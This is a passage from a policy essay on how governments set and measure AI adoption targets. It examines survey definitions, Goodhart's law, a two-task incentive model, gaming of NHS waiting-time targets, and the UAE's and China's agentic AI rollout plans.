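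The OECD ranked South Korea first among its members for AI adoption, with 28% of firms with ten or more employees using AI, far above the 5% baseline. Chang, in *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy*, attributes the gap to differences between surveys. The 28% comes from a 2022 survey that counted employees' personal use of AI as well as official adoption by the firm, and the same survey put manufacturers at 31%. A stricter survey of about 15,000 firms with at least 50 employees and 300 million won of capital found that 6% used AI in 2023, and Chang gives a rate of 3.8% for manufacturing.

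The government appears to have based its target on the stricter kind of measure, which makes 40% demanding. Under the looser kind, manufacturers were already at 31% before the target was set, most of the way from 5% to 40%. The choice of indicator therefore matters more than the level of the target, and anyone who checks the result in 2030 will need to know which survey it comes from.

Even the stricter measure may not capture what the government wants. The finance minister, Koo Yoonchul, justified the programme by citing the need for "AI-based manufacturing process innovation". In Chang's figures for all industries, 61.4% of firms' AI use was in developing products or services, and only 12.8% in improving production processes. A manufacturer that used AI to design packaging but not in production would still count as an adopter. The 500 pilot plants are a more precise goal because officials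 can visit them, but they are a tiny fraction of the country's manufacturers.

### China's 70% and the EU's 75%

China's best-known adoption targets have no published indicator. The "AI+" policy from the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart terminal devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It gives examples of smart terminals (connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, household devices and wearables) but doesn't say what the 70% is a share of. Press reports described the 2027 target as 70% of the population using AI, which is not in the policy.

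China's target could refer to the share of people who own an AI device, the share of new devices sold, the share of devices in use, or the share of firms that run an agent. The choice could decide whether China meets the target. Suppose that people keep their phones for four years and annual sales stay constant. If AI phones go from none to 70% of sales in a single year, they make up only 17.5% of the phones in use at the end of that year. Agents are harder to count, because one person may run a dozen and another may use one without knowing it.

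The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, notes the lack of guidance on measurement but thinks the tight timeline will push institutions to act quickly. That may be the target's purpose, since a vague number can show provinces and companies what Beijing wants even if nobody can audit it. But each of them can also choose the easiest interpretation. A phone maker could add an assistant to millions of handsets with one software update, and each handset might count towards the target even if its owner never opened the assistant.

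The EU's target has the opposite problem, because its definition is clear but covers much more than AI. Under the 2022 decision that set up the Digital Decade programme, at least 75% of EU firms should have taken up "one or more" of cloud computing services, big data and artificial intelligence by 2030, in line with their business operations. A firm that keeps its accounts in rented online software can therefore count towards the target without using any AI. According to the European Commission, about 55% of firms had taken up at least one of the three in 2023, but only 8% used AI.

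AI adoption in the EU has since risen to 20%, but the EU could still reach its 75% target mainly through cloud computing. Such a target is reasonable for a general digital programme but misleading when governments use it to judge their AI policies. OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* found that some member states monitor their AI strategies through Digital Decade targets or broader digital measures, and that few have commissioned external evaluations.

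### The cheapest way to raise each number

Imagine an economy with 1,000 firms. Of these, 900 are small, and 8% of them, or 72 firms, use AI. The other 100 are large, and half of them use it. Together that makes 122 firms, or 12.2%, which happens to be Canada's rate in 2025. Now suppose that the large firms employ 60% of all workers, and that adopters are of average size for their group. The share of workers whose employer uses AI is then

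0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.332

or 33.2%. Both numbers describe the same economy, but they would send an official to different firms:

| | Firms that use AI | Workers in those firms |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.2% | 33.2% |
| The other 50 large firms adopt | 17.2% | 63.2% |
| Instead, 478 more small firms adopt | 60.0% | 54.4% |

If the target is the number of firms using AI, a small firm counts as much as a large one and is much cheaper to convert. An official could offer free chatbot subscriptions to bakeries and hairdressers and ignore large firms. If the target is the number of workers in firms that use AI, each large firm counts as much as 13.5 small ones, so the official would do better to contact the head offices of 50 large firms. A licence for one marketing department would add all of a firm's employees to the count, including drivers and cleaners who never use the system.

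Counting the workers who use AI themselves would avoid that. But the official could then persuade employers to switch on an AI assistant in everyone's email and count anyone who clicked on it even once as a user.

This choice may be more limited in real economies than in the example. In Canada's 2026 survey, 19.9% of businesses with one to four employees used AI, compared with 27.8% of those with 100 or more. The gap is wider in the United States, where Willison calculates averages of 23.3% for the smallest firms and 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees.

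None of these measures captures how heavily AI is used, and much use is still light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI but executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected larger effects over the next three, including a 1.4% rise in productivity, so today's light use may be an early stage of more valuable use.

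The measures don't distinguish firms that test their AI systems from firms that don't, either. All 122 adopters in the example could stop testing their systems, and the rate would stay at 12.2%. If one of them tested its only AI system, found that it misread invoices and switched it off, the rate would eventually fall to 12.1%.

Concern about cybersecurity or privacy was the most common barrier to using AI in Canada's 2026 survey. It was reported by 30% of businesses with 100 or more employees, compared with 11.6% of those with one to four. A government can remove this barrier by making the tools safer or by persuading firms to worry less, and either would raise the adoption rate by the same amount.

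### Why statisticians keep the simple question

Simple counts have advantages. A manager can answer a yes-or-no question in seconds, and anyone can understand the result. An index of "meaningful adoption" would need weights for depth, quality and oversight, and a minister who disliked the score could dispute every one of them. Statisticians can also repeat a simple question for years to track change. Canada's rate tripled from 6.1% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2026, and that trend holds despite disagreements over definitions.

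The answers also seem to reflect what firms really do. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, observed that the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months began to climb in August 2024, and that actual use began to rise faster about six months later. European countries with high rates of AI use in production also tend to have high rates of use for any purpose, so even a narrow question gives roughly the right ranking.

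This defence works well for one survey with one wording, but less well for comparisons between countries. *AI measurement in ICT usage surveys* (2021) set out separate official definitions from Canada, Denmark, France, Israel, Japan, Korea and Sweden, alongside Eurostat's. Small differences are also open to dispute, because fewer than half of the 21,105 businesses in Canada's 2026 sample responded, and the Economic Innovation Group puts the standard error of American rates for single industries at one to three percentage points.

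Statisticians can count adopters and still ask for more detail. The Australian Government's *How we collect data on AI adoption* shows that small and medium-sized firms can answer that they use AI "broadly", instead of just yes. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) reports separately the proportion of staff who use AI, how often they use it and what the firm spends, and also covers policies on its use. Statistics Canada asked adopters in 2026 whether they had changed their training or staffing because of AI, and 44.4% said they had.

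Questions about how organisations check AI output are rarer. Research Money's *Canada is measuring AI adoption before it measures understanding* proposes that TechStat ask organisations how they validate it, what kinds of failure they detect and where they still need human review. Firms could answer these questions in the same questionnaire, without changing the simple count of how many use AI.

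## Why effort moves towards what a target measures

A government can raise its AI adoption rate even if no one tests the systems being adopted. Since the 1970s, economists and psychologists have studied what happens when people are rewarded on a measure that covers only part of their work. They generally expect people to shift effort towards the part that is measured. Some of the best evidence comes from English hospitals, and it is more mixed than the theory suggests.

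### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, proposed his law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy for the Reserve Bank of Australia. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives its wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Suppose a central bank notices that the amount of money in certain bank accounts rises and falls with inflation. If it restricts those accounts, banks will offer new kinds that serve the same purpose, and the relationship will break down. Steele points out that the relationship may have been real until then, but it depended on the institutions of the time, which change when somebody tries to exploit it.

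The same could happen to AI adoption rates. If free chatbot subscriptions lead firms to adopt AI without the skills that helped make earlier adopters productive, the adoption rate will become a weaker indicator of productivity.

People often quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's shorter version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Her version is stronger than Goodhart's, which includes the qualifier "tend to". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several ways a metric can fail, and place the failure at the point where further optimisation becomes "ineffective or harmful". Before that point, using the metric may improve things.

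The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s from evaluations of social programmes. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He cited a scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores improved. The contractors taught pupils the answers to particular questions in the final test. The scores stopped showing what pupils knew, which is the effect Goodhart described. The teaching also got worse, and Campbell's law covers this second effect as well.

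Campbell also described Soviet factories that made the heaviest nails when planners set targets by weight and the smallest when they set targets by number. A ministry that has to launch a set number of AI services could split one benefits portal into five. Officials who compile data for country rankings face the same temptation.

### A model with two tasks

Neither law predicts how far effort will move, but *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model that does. It uses the example of teachers, who can teach the basic skills that appear in tests or encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which tests don't measure. The model applies equally well to officials who both launch AI services and check them.

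Let t₁ be the effort that officials put into launching and t₂ the effort they put into checking. The government can count launches, which depend on effort and on luck (ε):

x = t₁ + ε

It has no measure of checking. It therefore pays officials

w = αx + β

where β is a fixed salary and α is the reward for each extra unit of measured output. Few governments pay civil servants by the launch, but α can stand for anything that makes a higher count valuable to them, such as promotion or a good mark in an assessment like the one the UAE uses for its ministers.

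Effort has a personal cost, C(t₁, t₂). Holmstrom and Milgrom keep this function general, but a simple version shows how it works:

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + kt₁t₂ − m(t₁ + t₂)

The squared terms make each extra hour of a task more tiring than the last. The term with k, a number between 0 and 1, makes the two tasks compete, so checking becomes more tiring as officials launch more. The last term is the satisfaction officials get from doing either task for its own sake. Without it, they would not check anything, because checking earns no reward.

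Officials add effort to each task until one more unit costs them as much as it brings in. For launching and checking, this gives

α = t₁ + kt₂ − m

0 = t₂ + kt₁ − m

and solving the two equations gives

t₁ = m/(1 + k) + α/(1 − k²)

t₂ = m/(1 + k) − kα/(1 − k²)

With a fixed salary alone, α is zero and officials divide their effort equally. Any reward for launches raises t₁ and lowers t₂. If m is 12 and k is ½, officials start with 8 units of effort on each task. A reward of 3 moves them to 12 units of launching and 6 of checking, and a reward of 12 moves them to 24 units of launching and none of checking. They still value checking as much as before, but launching has used up their energy.

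### When the best reward is weak or zero

The government wants the reward that does most for the public after subtracting the cost of effort and the cost of making officials' pay depend on luck. Let B₁ and B₂ be the public benefit from one more unit of launching and of checking, r how much officials dislike risk, and σ² how much luck affects the count. With the cost function above, Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution becomes

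α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − k²))

The top line of the formula is the benefit of more launching minus the benefit of the checking it displaces. If k is ½ and a unit of checking is worth twice as much as a unit of launching, the best reward is zero. If checking is worth even more, the formula gives a negative number, so officials would lose pay for each launch. But officials can hold back launches without any loss to themselves, so in practice the government should pay a fixed salary.

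The formula's denominator shows that the reward should also be weaker when luck matters more or officials dislike risk more. A perfect count of launches would remove luck from the formula, but the numerator could still be zero, because the problem comes from having no data on checking.

An extreme version of the model assumes that an hour of either task is equally tiring, so that only total hours matter. Even a small reward for launching then draws all effort away from checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the work is worthless without the neglected task, a fixed salary is best even for people who don't mind risk. People on a fixed salary will still do a certain amount of work willingly, and since they don't mind how it is divided between the tasks, they will follow their employer's instructions.

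The economists use this result to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays can be very disruptive: the builder might meet the deadline by taking less care. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can specify and inspect its quality. Similarly, a government could more safely reward agencies for launching AI systems if it could also judge how well they checked them.

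A ministry could also divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another, and offer strong rewards only to the first. The ministry could apply this by employing testers whose careers don't depend on the number of launches.

### A ministry with 100 staff-months

Suppose a ministry in the imaginary country has 100 staff-months a year for AI services. Launching a service takes 4 staff-months and checking it takes 6, so the ministry can launch and check 10 services. The government then sets a target of 20 launches without adding staff. The launches take 80 staff-months, which leaves enough time to check only 3 services, so the other 17 go live unchecked.

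The public may still be better off. Suppose that each service brings benefits worth 1 million crowns a year, that one in five has a serious fault, and that a check always finds the fault and leads to a repair. Without the target, the ministry produces benefits of 10 million crowns. With it, the benefits are 20 million, minus the damage from faults in one fifth of the 17 unchecked services, or 3.4 on average. If each fault costs h million crowns, the public gains

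20 − 3.4h

which is more than 10 million as long as h is below about 2.9. A fault in a tool that summarises meetings will probably cost less than that. A fault in a system that decides who gets benefits could easily cost more. The same target can therefore be sensible for one ministry and harmful for another, even if both respond to it in exactly the same way.

The conflict also depends on the budget and on how much staff time each check takes. With 200 staff-months, the ministry could launch and check all 20 services. If better tools cut the time for a check from 6 staff-months to 1, it could do both with the original 100.

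### When the model gives the wrong answer

Officials may care more about harm than about the count. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a London hospital trust, St George's, that twice drew attention to bad results in its own heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre. In the model, such people have a high m, so it takes a larger reward to stop them checking. But Bevan and Hood doubt that a government can rely on them for long. People who report honestly see colleagues rewarded for making their numbers look better, and some start doing it too.

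The model also fails if mistakes are discovered quickly. A payment system that pays everyone twice will embarrass the minister within days, so officials have a strong reason to test for that before launch. A sorting system that wrongly delays a few claims in every hundred may run for years before anyone notices a pattern. Targets should therefore weaken checks for obvious failures less than they weaken checks for subtle or rare ones.

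If missing the target has no consequences, as may be true of Canada's C$200 billion target, α is zero and effort doesn't move towards what the target measures. But then the target may also achieve very little.

### Whether checking speeds up adoption

The most important objection is that launching and checking may not compete in the long run. If careful checks make people trust government AI, each later launch becomes easier. In the model, k would then be negative, and a reward for launches would lead officials to check more.

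The imaginary ministry launches 10 services a year if it checks everything, or 20 in the first year if it rushes. Suppose it rushes, one of the unchecked services fails in public, and staff then need much more time per launch to win over sceptical users. The ministry will eventually fall behind one that checks everything only if each launch now takes more than 10 staff-months, two and a half times as long as before. If each takes 20, it manages 5 launches a year and the careful ministry catches up at the end of the third year, so officials with a two-year deadline would still do better by rushing.

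When one ministry's AI system fails, people may become wary of every ministry's AI. Careful checks by one ministry therefore benefit all of them, so each ministry has less reason to check than the government as a whole does.

The best available evidence that assurance builds trust comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the KPMG and University of Melbourne survey that Canada's strategy cites. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. On average, 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if assurance measures were in place. The figure was 84% for monitoring of accuracy and reliability, 84% for human ability to override the system, and 74% for independent third-party assurance. In 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the overall figure rose from 72% to 80% in two years.

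The researchers also found that the strongest predictor of trust was belief in existing safeguards combined with confidence in the organisations that use AI (coefficient 0.62). Expected benefits came next (0.23), while worry about risks had a coefficient of only −0.08. Trust predicted acceptance of AI (0.43). This matters especially for public services because 40% of respondents had low confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public's interest.

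These results show what people say would reassure them, but not whether they would use a service more after an agency had tested it. The estimates are also correlations, so trust in AI may be a result of heavy use instead of a cause. And belief in safeguards doesn't reliably show that they exist, since 83% of respondents didn't know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. A government might raise trust more cheaply with an advertising campaign than with a testing laboratory. University researchers ran the survey independently, but KPMG, which sells assurance services, helped to pay for it.

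Other results in the same survey suggest that adoption can rise quickly without people becoming much more confident in safeguards. In the 17 countries, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71% between 2022 and 2024, while people's opinion of existing safeguards hardly changed. Among employees who never used AI at work, only 12% gave distrust as a reason, while 58% said the tools were not helpful or necessary for their job. Distrust was a more common reason in several rich countries, including the United States and Australia, at 15 to 20%. Canadian firms, especially large ones, also worry about cybersecurity and privacy.

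The trust argument is therefore most convincing for services that people can refuse, and for large organisations with a lot to lose. It is weaker for small firms that haven't found a use for AI, and for benefits claimants who have no alternative to the ministry's system.

### What English hospitals did under pressure

In 2000, the government in England promised to end very long waits for planned hospital treatment. *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from the British health economics research organisation OHE, gives the timetable: the maximum wait fell from 18 months in 2000 to 15 in 2002, 12 in 2003, 9 in 2004 and 6 in 2005. From 2001, the health department also published star ratings that depended heavily on a few key targets. Managers of hospitals with poor ratings could lose their jobs, and critics called the system "targets and terror".

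Reported performance improved sharply. By March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10% of patients on waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had such a system. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some had managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but three years later the worst service reached nearly 70%.

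Bevan and Hood collected evidence that some of these numbers were false or were achieved by neglecting other care. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found signs that staff had "corrected" response times. The records showed a spike of calls just within eight minutes and suspiciously few just after. Auditors spot-checked 41 hospital trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. At one large hospital, managers met the target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't count. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. This case matches the two-task model most closely, because the hospital neglected the unmeasured task.

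Bevan and Hood estimated that between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed the targets, depending on the study. The range is rough because nobody audited the figures systematically, and much of the data came from the organisations being assessed. Most of the evidence emerged by chance, from inquiries and inspections. Bevan and Hood concluded that the reported improvements were dramatic, but that nobody knew how much of them was real.

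They also warned that a manager who expects next year's target to depend on this year's result has a reason not to do too well. In the Soviet Union, a wise director fulfilled 105% of the plan but never 125%. An official who could bring 40 AI services into use might likewise stop just above a target of 20. An organisation already above the target can also let its performance slip without penalty.

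### Evidence of real gains

Later research was more favourable to the targets. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England with Scotland, which had shared a health policy with England until 1999 but didn't adopt the new regime. They used hospital records from 1997 to 2004, leaving out the year of transition, and calculated

effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

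Comparing changes in England with those in Scotland removes any change that affected both countries equally. The average wait in England fell by 13 days relative to Scotland, and the wait at the 90th percentile, which only one patient in ten exceeded, fell by 55 days. Hospitals in England also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment. Propper and colleagues found no drop in emergency admissions, no sign that hospitals discharged patients sooner to free beds, and no rise in deaths. They found that hospitals under pressure removed or suspended patients from waiting lists, but saw no evidence that this harmed patients' health.

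Much of the 13-day effect comes from longer waits in Scotland rather than shorter ones in England. The estimate therefore assumes that English waits would also have lengthened without the policy. This is plausible, because waits in the two countries had followed similar trends beforehand, and waits also grew in Wales and Northern Ireland. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), a separate comparison by the same researchers, found that the size of the effect varied with the data source but that long waits fell relative to Scotland in every version. According to OHE (2016), the share of patients waiting more than six months fell by 6 or 7 percentage points.

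Scotland had a maximum wait of 12 months but put little pressure on hospitals to meet it. Because it neither published results for each hospital nor threatened managers' jobs, hospitals had less reason to manipulate their waiting lists, but patients also waited longer.

Emergency departments are a second well-studied case. From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours, a target later relaxed to 95%, as NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* explains. Bevan and Hood found signs of gaming in the run-up to the target. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time, and others cancelled operations during the weeks when officials measured performance. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in the department,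 but only 77% of those surveyed said they had.

In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) studied the cluster of patients who left emergency departments just before the four-hour limit. They estimated how waits would have been distributed without the cluster to work out how the target had changed patients' treatment. The target shortened the stay of affected patients by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, which suggests that they sometimes admitted people to meet the limit. Yet mortality fell by 14%.

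The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports a smaller relative effect over a longer period. Deaths within a year of the visit fell from 9% to 8.7% of affected patients, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The cost per year of healthy life was similar to that of treatments the health service routinely funds. The economists think shorter waits saved these lives, because deaths fell most among the groups whose waits fell most and did not fall more where admissions rose more. In their VoxEU article, they caution that this comparison doesn't prove causation.

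Bevan and Hood had treated a similar cluster at four hours as a sign of gaming, whereas Gruber and colleagues used the cluster to measure a policy that saved lives. Distorted numbers are therefore good evidence that people are responding to a target, but researchers have to look at patient outcomes to judge whether the response did harm. Bevan later defended the regime in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), which concludes that they have not.

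The hospital results don't carry over easily to AI. Long waits are bad for patients in themselves, so a target that shortens them does some good even if managers think of nothing else, whereas an AI service does good only if it works. Researchers could also test for hidden harm in hospitals because the state registers every death, independently of what hospital managers report. Few governments keep a comparable record of people whom an AI system has wrongly refused or delayed, and most governments in the OECD's survey have no channel for complaints.

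## How national targets reach ministries and local governments

English hospitals responded to waiting-time targets because managers could lose their jobs for missing them. National AI targets vary widely in how much officials have at stake. The UAE has linked its target to the careers of ministers and civil servants. China's cabinet sent its targets to every province and ministry and left these bodies to work out the details. Few EU governments report regularly on whether they are carrying out their AI strategies.

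### From the UAE's cabinet to its civil servants

In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a target of moving half of the federal government's work to AI agents within two years. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers, directors general and their organisations on their ability to adopt the change, speed in implementing the new standards, understanding of the technology and mastery of AI tools. These criteria don't explicitly include how few mistakes the agents make, although an assessor could consider mistakes when judging how well a minister has adopted AI.

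The vice president, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that runs it. The cabinet then told every ministry and federal body to form a team led by its minister or head. These teams are to convert "at least 50 per cent" of federal services and operations and set their own targets and indicators, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The wording does not specify whether each organisation must convert half of its own services or all of them together must convert half of the total.

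In May, Al Gergawi presented five lines of work to more than 400 senior officials, each with a named leader. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the leaders for operations and for services each have a 50% target, and that another leader is responsible for making complex decisions ten times faster. The training programme covers all 80,000 federal employees, and the government will link training directly to promotions, appointments and performance evaluation. Al Gergawi expects the trained workforce to have the productive capacity of 800,000 people. In the same speech he cited studies that found productivity gains of more than 40% in some sectors, but a 40% gain would make 80,000 people only as productive as 112,000.

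In June, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court went further than the cabinet had asked. Each promised to convert 75% of its operations and services within the two years, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. The ministry also created an award for its staff's three best AI agents, and the court planned a matching one. The awards are for "measurable impact", which is a better criterion than the number of agents if the judges count errors as well as hours saved.

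Unlike the Soviet factory director, UAE officials seem to have little reason to hold back, because the government compares them on ambition and has announced no target for after 2028. The ministry that promised 75% also runs the national programme, so it has a particular interest in showing that 50% is possible.

### What counts as a converted service

The government chose its 50% target before it had decided how to reach it. According to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), Al Gergawi told the prime minister on 12 May that his team had begun to identify the "requirements and mechanisms" for a 50% shift. The official announcements from April to November don't explain when a service counts as converted.

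The unit of the UAE's target has also changed. In April the target covered "sectors, services and operations". By August it covered "operations, services, and tasks", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). Suppose an agency offers ten services and handles 100,000 applications a year, of which 70,000 are licence renewals and 5,000 are for the five smallest services combined. Converting the five smallest services to agentic AI would cover 50% of services but only 5% of applications, while converting renewals alone would cover 10% of services and 70% of applications. A director who needs a high share of services would start with the small ones, even though the public would gain more from faster renewals.

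It is also unclear how much an agent has to do. In April, the prime minister spoke of "autonomous execution and decision-making". The first four federal agents, launched in May, sound more modest. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, one supports procurement teams, one helps check tax data, one finds information for customer service staff and one manages IT services. By August, officials were working under the principle "human leads, AI enables", Middle East AI News reported.

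Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly for its article *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target is achievable if it means "AI-assisted or AI-enabled services", particularly simple ones with many users. He expected problems of trust and accountability to limit autonomous decisions in complex areas. The looser definition makes the target easier to meet, but it may also be safer, because staff still make the decisions.

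The government may soon be able to use an even looser definition of a converted service. On 25 November the prime minister announced Mira, an AI assistant that will let people request any federal service in their own words. Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026) reports that Mira will be available from March 2027 and that all federal bodies must connect their services to it on cabinet-approved timetables. According to *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026), all services should be on it before the end of 2027. If a service counted as converted once people could request it through Mira, the government would reach 100% of services about four months before its deadline, even if caseworkers processed every application as before. Nothing indicates that the government plans to count this way, but it hasn't published a definition that would rule it out.

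England's health department set the same waiting-time limits for every hospital. In the UAE, by contrast, the minister whose performance is at stake leads the team that chooses the indicators, so two ministries could both report 50% but be measuring quite different things.

### Which checks the UAE requires

In June, more than 300 people from 50 federal bodies met to plan the first conversions. Sharjah 24's *UAE advances government AI transformation plan* (2026) reports that each body would pick one service or operation and spend 90 days on exploration, design and planning, but Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* reports that each body had to launch a service within that time. In the official account, the 90 days end with a plan for one service per organisation, which is a fairly cautious start.

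The criteria that participants discussed for choosing these services included the number of transactions and beneficiaries, how clear the procedures were, whether the data were ready, and the expected effect on quality, cost and customer satisfaction. Clear procedures and good data reduce the risk of errors, but the criteria did not include the harm a wrong decision would cause. Choosing services with many beneficiaries also favours those where a fault would affect the most people.

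The programme does include some checks. The government promised in April to introduce agents in phases, based on continuous assessment of performance and impact. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs plans to assess its readiness and run pilots before a full launch. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, is responsible for procedures and approved guidelines for adopting AI assistants. The cabinet has also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the strategy approved in November aims to run at least 90% of agents and other agentic systems on secure government infrastructure. This protects data and could make monitoring easier, but it doesn't prevent an agent from refusing a valid claim.

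Faisal also describes an "Agent Control Tower" that AI systems and human reviewers will audit continuously. This could be the most important safeguard in the programme, but Faisal doesn't explain what the reviewers will look for or whether they can stop an agent. Neither Al Bayan nor Gokulan mentions the tower in reporting the same cabinet decisions.

Health care may get stricter rules, because the cabinet has approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in health that will cover licensing, accreditation, safety standards and legal liability. A licensing rule could require AI systems to be approved before they are used. For other services, the government has not required any check before a service counts towards the 50% target.

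Manish Ranjan, who studies government technology at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that governments should set in advance which decisions an agent can make alone, which need human review and which people must make themselves. He also called for audits to continue after launch, partly because a system may treat people unequally in a country with many languages and cultures.

One target in the November strategy could reward careful checking. The government wants to improve the quality and accuracy of its outputs by 90%. This makes sense only as a cut in errors, because accuracy that is already high can't rise by 90%. If officials now get 95% of decisions right, the target would mean cutting errors from 5% of decisions to 0.5%. To show such a cut, a ministry would have to recheck a sample of decisions that people made without AI, and later a sample made with agents. It would then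 be measuring part of assurance alongside adoption, which in the two-task model makes it safer to reward launches. But the reported target has no baseline or method, so a ministry could use a customer satisfaction survey instead of rechecking decisions.

### Progress by the end of November 2026

By September the project had finished its first phase, in which officials built skills, surveyed government services and set priorities. Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) reports that ministries had submitted projects for launch in the next phase. In November the government announced 17 partners for FedAI, including Microsoft, IBM and Google Cloud. It also enlisted nine technology companies for the training programme (Ata, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, 2026).

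None of these announcements gives the share of services converted so far. Al Gergawi said in May that his ministry ran about 140 AI assistants, but that number doesn't show how much of the ministry's work they do. About seven of the 24 months have passed, and much of that time went on preparation. Technologies usually spread slowly at first, so the project isn't necessarily behind. But ministries will have to do most of the converting in the remaining 17 months, and they will be most tempted to shorten tests near the end.

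The approach is also spreading to local government. The federal target does not cover the emirate of Dubai's own departments, but in October the emirate launched a programme to assess hundreds of possible uses of AI agents in 33 organisations, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026).

### From China's cabinet to ministries and provinces

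China's cabinet, the State Council, addressed its "AI+" policy of August 2025 to every provincial government and ministry, but didn't assign any of them a share of its 70% target for smart devices and agents, which has no published indicator. It asked the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, to coordinate the work, and told regions and departments to "tailor implementation to local conditions". A province with many factories can therefore concentrate on industrial agents, and one with many farms on crop monitoring. This flexibility suits a country of China's size, but it also means that nobody can show that a particular province has missed the target.

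The ministries' version is more concrete. In December 2025, eight central bodies led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) drew up a plan for manufacturing. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) contains these goals for 2027:

| Goal | Number |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models in deep use in manufacturing | 3 to 5 |
| "High-level" industrial agents | 1,000 |
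| High-quality industrial datasets | 100 |
| Typical application scenarios in wide use | 500 |
| Globally influential companies that lead their ecosystems | 2 to 3 |
| Benchmark enterprises | 1,000 |
| Safety and security governance | None: "comprehensively enhance" capabilities |

Officials can count almost everything in this table, but some of the targets are easier to meet than they seem. The ministries will "select" the benchmark enterprises, so they can meet that goal by publishing a list of 1,000 names. The difficulty of the goal for agents depends heavily on what counts as "high-level". The head of ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, said at the UAE's May retreat that its employees had already built 3,000 agents that were in daily use. If simple agents like these counted, a single large company could meet the goal for all of Chinese manufacturing.

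The promise to "comprehensively enhance" safety, by contrast, is too vague for anyone to show that officials failed to keep it. An official with time for one more task before the end of 2027 therefore has more reason to find the thousandth agent than to improve the testing of the other 999. The plan does contain specific safety work, including safety assessments for self-driving cars and access controls for agents. A numerical target might not improve this work much, because officials could meet a target of 1,000 safety tests with superficial ones.

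Under the plan, local governments mainly provide support. The ministries encourage them to give firms vouchers for computing power and AI models, and want high-tech zones to deploy new products on a large scale. State-owned companies may face more pressure. The ministries want centrally controlled ones to go first, and the commission that supervises state assets, one of the eight bodies behind the plan, helps appoint their leaders.

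### Growth targets and promotion in China

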